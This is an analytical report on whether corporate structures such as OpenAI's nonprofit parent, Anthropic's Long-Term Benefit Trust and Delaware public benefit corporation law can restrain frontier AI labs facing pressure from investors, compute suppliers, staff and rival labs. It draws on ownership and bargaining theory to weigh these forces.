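# Whether corporate structure can restrain a frontier AI lab under race and investor pressure

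## The labs, their legal forms and the pressures on them

Frontier AI labs are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most large companies legally exist to earn money for their shareholders. Two of the leading labs, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have also written a public mission into their legal structure and given people other than ordinary investors the power to choose directors. Their founders expected commercial pressure to encourage cutting corners and wanted a structure that could withstand it. Lawyers, former directors and the companies disagree about whether such a structure works.

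Suppose a lab has finished training a model that would sell well. Its safety researchers have found behaviour they cannot explain and ask for three more months of testing, and most of the board agrees. But many of the staff hold shares and want to launch. The lab has already booked the computing capacity to serve the model, investors are counting on the growth, and a rival's comparable model is nearly ready. People disagree about whether nonprofit control of the lab, or a board elected by a trust, would make any difference to the decision.

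Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that labs face a trade-off between time on the market with the best model, which is worth money, and time spent testing, which makes researchers more confident that a launch is safe. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee already has the written power to favor testing. It may halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a review by a group of critics of the company's agreements with two state attorneys general. Having this power does not guarantee that a committee would use it when everyone else wants to release.

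### Who decides inside a company

A share in a company usually carries a claim on its profits and a vote, but the two can be separated. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon and Google's combined stake in Anthropic at about 28%, yet neither company has a vote on general matters.

Shareholders vote mainly to elect the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Investors in young companies usually want more than a vote. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the standard deal, in which venture capital firms take board seats and buy preferred shares, which carry special rights and are often paid out before other shares.

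Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. Legal forms differ mainly in whose benefit that is. In an ordinary American corporation it is broadly the shareholders', so directors who delay a product should be able to connect the delay to the company's long-run value. They often can, because a dangerous launch may ruin a company and courts seldom second-guess that kind of judgment, so even an ordinary board has some room for caution.

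A nonprofit has no owners and may not pay out its surplus. Its directors owe a duty to its charitable purpose, which state attorneys general can enforce in court. A nonprofit that controls a business is called a nonprofit parent. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) recounts that it did so because its leaders concluded that donations could not pay for frontier models. Investors in the subsidiary accepted a cap on their returns, and its operating agreement ranked the mission above profit. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

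A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware statute that Frazier quotes, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose, but they need not put that purpose first. Israel told TIME that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". He said shareholders would find it harder to sue directors for putting safety ahead of profit, but he knew of no way for the public to sue directors for failing to do so.

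A purpose trust holds property to advance a goal, rather than to benefit particular people as an ordinary trust does. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) in 2023 as a purpose trust under Delaware common law, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust holds a special class of share that has no claim on profits and one important right, to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

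### The forms in use in December 2026

OpenAI's business is now OpenAI Group PBC. Its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic is a PBC that has traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. The Trust elects the majority of Anthropic's board, and the company's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation. Meta is also an ordinary listed corporation, but Mark Zuckerberg controls it through shares with extra votes. Anthropic's founders borrowed from this model, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class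 share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). xAI belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 and in which Elon Musk holds about 84% of the votes, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

### Four pressures and how they reach a board

Labs have paid for their growth largely by selling shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and reportedly another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it plans to list in 2027 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic (2026) announced that its share listing and a private sale alongside it came to about $119.5 billion before fees. Seven chip and cloud companies provided $26.0 billion of that.

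Investors can put pressure on a company without holding board seats. A company that expects to sell more shares cares about the price it will get, and a postponed launch can lower it. A start-up that fails to grow as planned may have to sell new shares for less than the last ones (a down round). Fan and Nguyen explain that the new investors may then install their own board or force earlier investors to give up their preferred shares.

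Even a nonprofit parent can have money at stake. The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Those interests include a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain worry that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

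Some labs face more pressure to raise capital than others. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October prospectus, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion before the listing, so a late launch alone would not have left it short of money. OpenAI is approaching its own listing from a weaker position. EconoTimes reports that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections.

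A lab must also make payments on a fixed schedule, because it orders computing capacity long before it needs it. It buys this capacity from compute partners, chiefly the cloud businesses of a few very large technology companies. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. By contrast, most of Anthropic's customers pay by use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

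Zinner reads the final prospectus as putting those commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, or nearly $6 billion a month. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Almost $18 billion would fall due during a three-month delay. The lab would still sell its older models, so the delay would cost it only the extra sales from the new one, but it took on the commitments assuming that kind of growth. OpenAI is in a similar position, with more than $665 billion in chip and data centre commitments, according to a July report that Deutscher cites.

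Some compute partners are also shareholders and lenders. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom has offered Anthropic up to $42 billion of credit, at 9% interest, towards the rent on its chips, and that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google has since provided part of its money by buying shares at the listing, and Zinner counts $10 billion of its conditional financing as still undrawn. A delayed model could quickly worry the board, because revenue could then miss a target and money that the lab had counted on might not arrive. Zinner rightly warns, however, that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used one to pressure Anthropic.

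Staff put pressure on a board from inside the lab because they are paid partly in shares, so a delay that lowers the share price or postpones a listing costs them personally. In August 2026, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees at a company valuation of $852 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*, 2026). Staff have more at stake than that figure, which counts only the shares they sold. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's employees sold less stock than investors had reportedly offered to buy, and 金融界 suggests that some were waiting for a better price after the listing.

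Employees also have leverage because they can leave and take much of a lab's knowledge about training models with them. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, most of the staff threatened to go to Microsoft, and he was back within days. But staff do not always want speed. In July 2026 the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly called on the United States to control the pace of AI development. They were asking for a rule that would bind every lab, not for their own employer to go slower than its rivals.

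Rivals influence a lab through what its directors expect them to do next, since they hold no shares in the lab and have no contracts with it. The intervals between releases are short. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and released its successor, GPT-6 Astra, before the end of September, at most four months later. A lab that delays a release by three months for more tests may find that a competitor has released a new generation of model in the meantime.

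A lab's sales seem to depend on how good its models are. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a slow first half of 2026, with growth picking up after the launch of Sol. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% from the second quarter to the third, which was slow by its own standards, and Mowshowitz thinks this was largely because its models had fallen behind in practical quality. Neither account isolates the effect of the models. Brockman also credited a new productivity application, and Mowshowitz mentions complaints about data retention and a possible summer lull. Still, a board deciding whether to delay a release has little better evidence of how the delay would affect sales.

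A lab can also present its fear of falling behind as part of its mission. Anthropic holds that it must train leading models in order to do good safety research on them. Daniel Colson, who directs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that keeping up at the frontier was the company's "overwhelming priority". Directors who accept Anthropic's reasoning could vote for an early launch in good conscience, without considering investors at all. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

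### What counts as restraint

Answering the question requires a definition of "restrain" that can be tested against evidence. In this report, a structure restrains a lab when it causes the lab to forgo something profitable that it would otherwise have done.

The delayed model would be a case of restraint if the managers wanted to launch it and directors elected by the Trust refused, or if the managers never proposed a launch because they knew those directors would refuse. The delay would not be restraint in this sense if the lab had too few chips to serve the model, if its lawyers feared lawsuits, or if a cautious chief executive would have waited at any company. A power on paper does not count until it changes a decision, or at least someone's expectation of one. The OpenAI committee's right to halt a release is for now a means of restraint. An instance of restraint would be a release that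 the committee stopped or that managers held back because of the committee.

The condition "because of the structure" is the hardest to check. Managers who drop a plan because they expect the board to refuse it leave little evidence, and a company has a strong incentive to describe a delay as principled, whatever its cause. Open conflict between a board and its managers is therefore unusually informative, as are comparisons between labs that face the same temptation under different legal forms. The test also doesn't measure whether the restraint was wise, since a board could pass it by blocking a launch that would have done a great deal of good.

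### Four positions

Some people think legal form can restrain a lab, because rules about who elects the directors and what they must weigh give a board the power and legal room to resist pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told TIME that watching OpenAI's crisis had reinforced his confidence in his company's approach. Others think staff, compute suppliers and investors hold the real power, because they can withhold what the lab needs regardless of its charter. Some critics fear that mission guardians (people who choose their own successors, answer to no investor and may put the mission above profit) will do harm by using their power. Still others, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, think only outside regulation can bind a lab. Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Sam Altman when they were OpenAI directors, and wrote the following year that self-regulation "will end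 up unenforceable" without external oversight, especially under the pressure of immense profits.

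## The case that legal form can restrain a lab

The case for legal form begins with people who have no contract with a lab. Customers, staff and suppliers can demand terms that reflect what they stand to lose, but bystanders harmed by a dangerous model cannot. Economists call such harms externalities. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its 2023 explanation of its structure, Anthropic says it expects AI to produce very large externalities before law and custom adapt. Ordinary corporate law does little to help outsiders, since only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic therefore wanted its directors to answer partly to people with no money in the company.

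In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) criticize such arrangements and trace them to three beliefs: that a firm should serve society as well as its investors and staff, that directors appointed by investors will not do this, and that guardians who answer to nobody can do it. They still accept that guardians inside a lab could benefit society, because AI may threaten humanity and governments have limited ability to regulate it.

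Lawyers can turn these beliefs into pressure on a board in five ways. They can change who picks the directors, what directors may consider, who may sue them, who may amend the charter (the company's founding document), and who holds vetoes or rights to information.

### Choosing and removing directors

A board can dismiss the chief executive, so whoever picks the board has indirect power over everyone below it. Anthropic described its Trust as "a different kind of stockholder". Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who designed the Trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three. OpenAI makes a similar case for its nonprofit. In a 2025 statement that Frazier quotes, it called the nonprofit's board "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities".

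Directors who want another term have a reason to consider what the trustees would think of a decision, so the trustees can influence the board even when they don't intervene. Anthropic expected the Trust to intervene in extreme events, not in ordinary commercial choices, where it believes safety and sales mostly support each other. The trustees could, for example, make sure that executives have incentives to test future models for catastrophic risks, even if testing delays their release. In 2026 Anthropic described the Trust more broadly, as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

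The Trust's power to replace directors is slow and blunt in a crisis. Trustees who oppose the launch of an undertested model cannot order a delay by voting their shares, but they can replace directors until a majority prefers to wait. The new directors would still owe duties to stockholders. TIME inferred that directors elected by the Trust could probably not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board did in 2023. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, was reassuring worried investors on this point, and what reassured them also limits how far the Trust can restrain the company.

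### What directors may weigh and who can sue them

Both labs' operating companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's charter to name at least one public benefit (General Corporation Law, section 362) and its board to balance that benefit against the interests of shareholders and affected people (section 365(a)). Section 365(a) sets no weights for the three interests, so a board may comply whether it nearly always favours returns or often sacrifices them.

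The lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only as a means to long-term value for stockholders. The board of a public benefit corporation (PBC), by contrast, could postpone a launch even when the harm would fall entirely on outsiders and the company would never recover the lost sales.

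Courts defer heavily to the balance that PBC directors strike. Under section 365(b), directors have done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself make a director interested, so a director who would profit from an early launch can usually vote for it and still receive this deference. The rule protects a board whether investors object to its caution or someone thinks it has carelessly neglected the mission.

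Only shareholders can sue to enforce the board's balancing duty. Section 367 requires them to hold together at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported for OpenAI in November, 2% is $25 billion of stock. If OpenAI lists, $2 million of stock would be enough. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, so a small fund or a group of worried employees could now hold enough to sue its board.

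Shareholders who sued to enforce the mission would probably lose, because courts defer to directors' decisions, and they could seldom expect damages. Under section 365(c), directors who fail to balance investors' interests with the public's have not acted disloyally or in bad faith unless they had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the mission, because directors owe them no duty merely because they have an interest in the stated benefit. People injured by a product may have other claims, but those claims would not enforce the mission.

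Anthropic's Trust has a similar gap. Morley and his colleagues say the company can enforce the Trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that such stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company but would be very unlikely to sue trustees who allow a profitable but unsafe product. Nonprofit control is stronger in this respect because it gives state attorneys general standing to act for the public.

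### Amendments, vetoes and information

Whoever can amend the charter can undo the other protections. Delaware used to make this harder for public benefit corporations (PBCs). In 2017, section 363 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* still required special votes for certain amendments and mergers, and the appendices to a 2021 guide by the law firm Morris Nichols put the threshold at two-thirds. The current section 363 has no such rule, so a company that wants its PBC status to be hard to drop must write the protection into its own charter.

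The power to amend a company's governing rules is mostly useful in ordinary times, because few people design a new institution correctly at the first attempt. In a crisis, it is also the obvious way to bypass the people meant to restrain the company. Anthropic's 2023 design tried to account for both situations. The trustees could agree changes with the stockholders or, before the Trust gained its majority on the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the technology grew more powerful. The terms have since changed, and on Mowshowitz's reading of the October 2026 prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

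The mission can also change. Anthropic's 2021 charter committed the company to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), and later versions use different wording. The company's 2023 explanation describes the aim as humanity's long-term benefit. Either phrase could cover almost any product, which helps explain why the Trust's designers relied more on who holds power than on the wording of the mission.

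Fan and Nguyen note that venture capital firms often receive a veto over major corporate actions along with their board seats. The Trust's original terms gave it advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, which is weaker than a veto. Trustees could also request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, though Anthropic could refuse in order to protect customers' confidences or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

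These rights let trustees ask for test results in ordinary times, so they can learn of a dispute while there is still time to act. In a crisis, notice of a merger would give them a chance to change the board before the deal closed. A veto is quicker because nobody has to be replaced first, and the OpenAI committee's power to halt a release applies directly to the delayed launch. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring every AI start-up to set up a board-level safety committee.

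### Permission without obligation

None of these rules requires a board to be cautious. Courts already give ordinary directors much of the same freedom by deferring to their decisions under the business judgment rule. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, some scholars consider the PBC nearly redundant for this reason. The economists Hart and Zingales (2017) are also sceptical, arguing in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that if shareholders can rarely win a suit over lost value, a suit over an unkept mission would be even harder to win.

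Supporters reply that legal permission matters when a board wants to be careful and its shareholders do not. Israel told TIME that Anthropic did not want to be "railroaded" into launching a model whose safety it doubted. At an ordinary company, the business judgment rule would cover most such delays, but directors would be unwise to say openly that a delay would permanently cost shareholders money. Hart and Zingales note that a board can lose the rule's protection by stating that it is not maximizing value. PBC directors can openly acknowledge such a loss and record it in the minutes.

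The PBC form also removes the excuse that the law requires a company to maximize shareholders' returns. Martin Shkreli, chief executive of the drug company Turing, claimed that Delaware law obliged him to do so when Turing raised the price of Daraprim fiftyfold. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, since he could have declined to raise the price on the ground that the damage to Turing's reputation would be disastrous. But a board that sincerely makes the same mistake will act as if it had that duty, and the mistake is much harder to make at a PBC.

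The legal difference between a PBC and an ordinary corporation is largest when the company is sold. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price for shareholders, under a doctrine named after the 1986 *Revlon* case. In July 2026, Delaware Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook ruled that this duty does not bind PBC directors. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, this was the first Delaware decision on PBC directors' duties. (Simmerman is one of the lawyers who designed Anthropic's Trust.) Under the ruling, a PBC board could sell a lab to a careful buyer even if a reckless one had offered more.

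MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies, was short of cash in 2025. An independent committee of its board approved a rescue by two existing lenders that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued because they thought the committee should have found a better deal, and Cook dismissed the claim under section 365(b).

This is good evidence that the law would protect a willing board, though the PBC form may not have decided the outcome. Greco and Guarnera report that Cook would almost certainly have dismissed the claim anyway under section 144, which Delaware strengthened in 2025 and which also covers ordinary corporations. The stockholders had also conceded that the committee was independent and challenged only its search for value. The committee had accepted its financiers' terms, and Delaware's courts have yet to rule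 on a PBC board that turned down money for the sake of its mission.

### Remedies for a founder

Hart and Zingales ask how a founder can keep a company to its purpose after she has sold it. In their example the company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to other people. Society is better off with the clean choice, by $100 to $90. Let λ be the weight that a shareholder gives to the damage, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who counts it in full. She prefers the clean choice if

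λ > (150 − 100) / 60 = 5/6.

The founder may pass this test, but a later buyer who cares only about money can pay more than $100 for the company, switch it to the dirty method and keep the difference. Hart and Zingales call this tendency amoral drift.

They consider several remedies and have doubts about most of them. The founder could stagger the directors' terms, which slows a takeover, or keep most of the votes while selling most of the shares, as Google's and Facebook's founders did. She could write the clean choice into the charter if she could foresee every situation in which it would arise. A general mission statement is easier to write, but courts would struggle to enforce it. She could also appoint like-minded directors who choose their own successors. They argue that this works well in charities, where taste matters more than competence, but can keep bad managers in place in a business.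 They are interested in a variation where the founder gives a charitable foundation a large block of shares, as at the brewer Carlsberg.

The labs have combined these remedies. Anthropic has a mission statement, founders with extra votes and trustees who choose their successors, while OpenAI's Foundation resembles the Carlsberg arrangement. Both structures partly avoid the problem with self-renewing boards, because the guardians sit outside the operating company and can remove directors who tolerate bad managers. Hart and Zingales would rather let shareholders vote on policy, which produces the clean choice whenever the median shareholder's λ is above the threshold. A founder who expects it to be below the threshold needs guardians.

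Research on foundation-owned companies, most of them European, is somewhat encouraging. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter reports that they are relatively profitable, and that scholars credit them with resisting short-term pressure or preserving a mission. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers and think of themselves as owners. According to the chapter, trustees on one-year terms, as at Anthropic, are unlikely to develop that attitude. Fried and Reiter see a larger difference in that a frontier lab might face a sharp conflict between its mission and its investors. Bosch has a mission-minded owner but no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk's foundation has much the same goals as the company's outside investors, so neither has had to manage such a conflict.

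### Who joins, who invests and what gets discussed

A structure might also restrain a lab by affecting whom it attracts, even if no one uses a formal power. OpenAI once advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and Frazier thinks the cap on their returns was meant to attract people who shared OpenAI's long-term aims. In Hart and Zingales's model, buyers who foresee that the company will make the clean choice pay only $100 for it, so the founder bears the cost of restraint and later owners have little cause to complain.

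The evidence for this kind of selection is thin. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, left in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. He may have chosen Anthropic more for its culture or colleagues than for its legal form. OpenAI's structure should also have selected its staff, but most of them sided with Altman against the nonprofit's board in 2023. OpenAI has since dropped the cap, so the cap can no longer filter new investors.

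Section 366 also requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on its objectives, the standards it uses and its success in meeting them. Since the July ruling, lawyers, including the firm Wachtell Lipton, have advised PBC boards to keep a clear record that they considered the relevant interests (*Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). A director who wants more testing can therefore insist on a proper discussion. But the company need not publish the report or let an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it, and a board can carefully record that it considered the public's interests and still vote to launch.

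### What the view predicts

If this view is right, open conflict would be rare. The guardians would choose some directors whom investors would not have chosen, and executives' pay and testing schedules would reflect the mission. A lab with weak guardians could look just as calm, so the better tests are decisions where caution means losing money. The board would sometimes refuse a profitable launch or deal, and the directors who refused would keep their seats. Labs without such a structure would go ahead more often when faced with the same temptation.

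The guardians' powers should also stay the same or grow as more money is at stake. Anthropic's original design followed this pattern, making the Trust harder to override over time. Investors who believe the restraint works should pay less for the lab's shares than for shares in an otherwise identical company without it. If a lab weakened its guardians shortly before they were likely to cost it money, that would be strong evidence against the view that legal form can restrain a lab.

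## The case that staff, compute suppliers and investors hold the real power

A board elected by a trust can lawfully order a three-month delay, but it cannot make researchers stay through it or investors buy the lab's next issue of shares. People who doubt that legal form can restrain a lab accept that the guardians have the powers the charter gives them, but think the lab depends too heavily on its staff, compute suppliers and investors for the guardians to use those powers against them. Economists worked out much of the theory behind this view decades before frontier labs existed, while arguing about what it means to own a firm.

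### What an owner controls

No contract covers everything. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides the rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which cover whatever the contract leaves out. It defines ownership as holding the residual rights. Suppose a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book and then wants more. Grossman and Hart point out that if the contract doesn't mention a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to have one. The publisher will probably get its copies, since both sides gain from a deal, but the printer can demand more of the profit. A lab that rents its chips is in the publisher's position whenever it needs something its cloud contract doesn't mention.

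Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset. This gives the owner some control over people too, because workers who will need the asset later have a reason to please whoever can deny them access. Their example is a yacht with a chef, a skipper and one customer, a tycoon. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to the tycoon, but the parties can't fix the chef's reward in advance, so they must bargain later.

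If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper's agreement and the tycoon's. An equal three-way split of the 240 would give the chef 80, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can hire another skipper and split the 240, so the chef expects 120 and learns.

On this theory, guardians who control a lab's assets should have considerable influence over its staff. Researchers need large numbers of chips and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so anyone who expects to need them next year has a reason to work on what the guardians value. But Hart and Moore assume that the chef has no other yacht to go to, while a researcher at a frontier lab could move to several other labs.

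### Power without ownership

In *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991), John Moore starts from the premise that nobody can buy or sell people's skills and knowledge. In his theory, people influence each other by controlling physical things. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argue that access to a critical resource can encourage investment better than ownership does, because access gives people power only if they make the right investments, such as learning to use the resource well, while an owner has power regardless. The resource may be a machine, an idea or a talented person.

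Rajan and Zingales give the example of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*. Institutional investors who disliked the agency's direction tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The investors still owned the agency, but it had lost a sizeable part of its business. His colleagues and clients had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him.

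Rajan and Zingales think the directors should have reduced the agency's reliance on one man much earlier, by deciding who reported to whom and who saw which clients. Mission guardians would find this hard to copy, since their main power is to choose directors and they have little say in how a lab organizes its research. In *The Governance of the New Enterprise* (2000), Rajan and Zingales conclude that the study of corporate governance should shift from conflicts between managers and shareholders to how a firm gains enough power to motivate its people.

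*In Search of New Foundations* (Zingales, 2000) contrasts the old industrial corporation, which had many physical assets and tight control over its employees, with newer firms whose most crucial asset is human capital. A frontier lab has features of both, because it needs enormous amounts of hardware and also depends on researchers who would be hard to replace. Its owner therefore has more power than an advertising agency's but less than a car factory's.

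### A bargaining example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab's owner and its staff can produce 100 together. Without the staff, the lab's assets would be worth 10, and the staff could produce 70 at a rival. Staying together therefore gains them 100 − (10 + 70) = 20. If they split this gain equally, the staff get 70 + 10 = 80 and the owner gets 10 + 10 = 20, a fifth of the value, despite having legal title to everything the lab has.

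Now suppose the staff's outside option, which is what they could get elsewhere, falls from 70 to 20. Staying together now gains them 70, so the owner gets 10 + 35 = 45 and the staff get 55. The charter is the same as before. In general, if V is the value they produce together, a the value of the assets alone and s the staff's outside option,

owner's share = (V + a − s) / 2.

Every extra dollar that the staff could earn elsewhere costs the owner fifty cents.

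The example also shows how costly a delay the guardians can impose without losing the staff. Suppose they control the lab, want no money for themselves and would give the staff everything left after a delay. If the delay costs c, the staff get 100 − c, and they will stay as long as this is at least 70. The delay can therefore cost up to 30. If the staff's outside option were 20, the limit would be 80. The lab must also pay its investors and compute suppliers out of the same money, so the real limits are lower.

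This argument treats the staff as one person who cares only about money. Researchers disagree with each other, and one resignation rarely costs a lab most of its value. Staff are strongest when they threaten to leave together, as most of OpenAI's staff did in a letter in November 2023. Some also value caution for its own sake and would accept less money to work at a lab that delays. So human-capital power, the influence staff have because they can leave, could push a lab toward speed or toward caution.

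### What sets the outside option

California law voids most non-compete clauses, which stop people from working for a competitor after they leave a job. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a researcher can usually move from one to the other without waiting. Where courts enforce these clauses, she might have to wait a year, and much of what she knew would be out of date by then. Trade-secret law still forbids her to take code or model weights out of a California lab, but she remembers which experiments worked and which wasted months.

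A researcher's bargaining power depends partly on what rival labs will pay. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that AI developers had little reason to fear layoffs or low wages, two things that usually put employees at odds with a profit-seeking employer. A faster race raises pay for experienced researchers, so staff gain bargaining power as the lab comes under more pressure to hurry.

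Staff who leave a lab also need chips. Rajan and Zingales cite a finding that the founders of 71% of the companies on a list of young, fast-growing American firms had exploited an opportunity created by their previous employer. They argue that easier finance had let groups of managers break away and buy the same equipment as their old firm. But a group that wanted to train a frontier model would need billions of dollars' worth of computing, so for most researchers the realistic alternative is another lab or a large technology company. A compute partner can therefore weaken a board by threatening to withhold chips from the lab and by offering jobs and chips to the lab's staff.

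Labs can make leaving more expensive for staff through delayed vesting, which means employees receive their shares only if they stay for several years. Rajan and Zingales describe this as glue that holds a firm together. It should help the guardians by reducing what staff would gain from leaving, but it also gives staff a personal interest in the share price and so in an early launch.

### Amoral drift and superstakeholders

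Amoral drift, the loss of a company's social commitments under market pressure, is especially hard to stop when a company has many small shareholders. Hart and Zingales explain that a shareholder may dislike the damage a takeover bidder plans to do, but her few shares will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds, so she doesn't feel responsible and sells. Directors who foresee such a bid start doing the damage themselves to keep control.

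OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies with no large body of small shareholders when the *Harvard Law Review* published *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* in 2025. The chapter argues that both had guarded against a threat from such shareholders that hardly existed, and had created a larger one by paying staff and suppliers in shares. It calls these staff and suppliers superstakeholders. They want profit as much as any investor does, and they can also cripple the lab by withdrawing their work or their chips. Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would in effect be paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

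Employees on fixed salaries and suppliers owed fixed payments usually prefer a stable company, because they gain little if it does very well and lose if it collapses. Shares give them a reason to accept more risk. The labs paid in shares because start-ups have little cash and banks seldom lend to them. In February 2024, OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million at the earlier price had risen to about $2.8 million.

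The argument explains well why staff would have reason to resist a cautious board. It explains less well what happened at OpenAI, because employees may follow a chief executive for reasons other than money, and the chapter itself presents its account of those events as speculation. Anthropic has listed its shares since the chapter appeared, so it now has small shareholders like those in Hart and Zingales's theory. A hostile bid could hardly succeed while the founders control most votes, but employees and suppliers who hold shares can exert the same pressure as before.

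### Investors and the next round of money

Fried and Reiter quote the law professor Roberto Tallarita, who wrote after OpenAI's crisis that creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" because labs need so much cash. An article in ProMarket argues that investors are unlikely to provide that much without receiving control rights. Anthropic is a partial counterexample, since Amazon and Google hold large stakes without a vote on general matters. But an investor may not need a vote to influence a lab if it will decide whether to pay for next year's chips.

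*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) explains how venture capital firms gain power over a start-up by paying in stages. As the start-up uses up its cash, it depends more on the next payment, and an investor can demand a change of strategy in return, such as an earlier launch. The start-up can look for money elsewhere, but other investors will wonder why its existing investors, who know the company best, have refused to pay.

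Weiss shows that such pressure can work even on a perfectly public-spirited controller. In his example, an investor will let a start-up fail unless it releases its first product immediately. A safety feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10 but take time to build. If the company closes, the product's net value is 0.

| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | What the controller does under pressure | Loss to society from the pressure |
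|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Releases nothing, as it would have done anyway | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Releases nothing and lets the company fail | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Releases the product without the feature | 10 |

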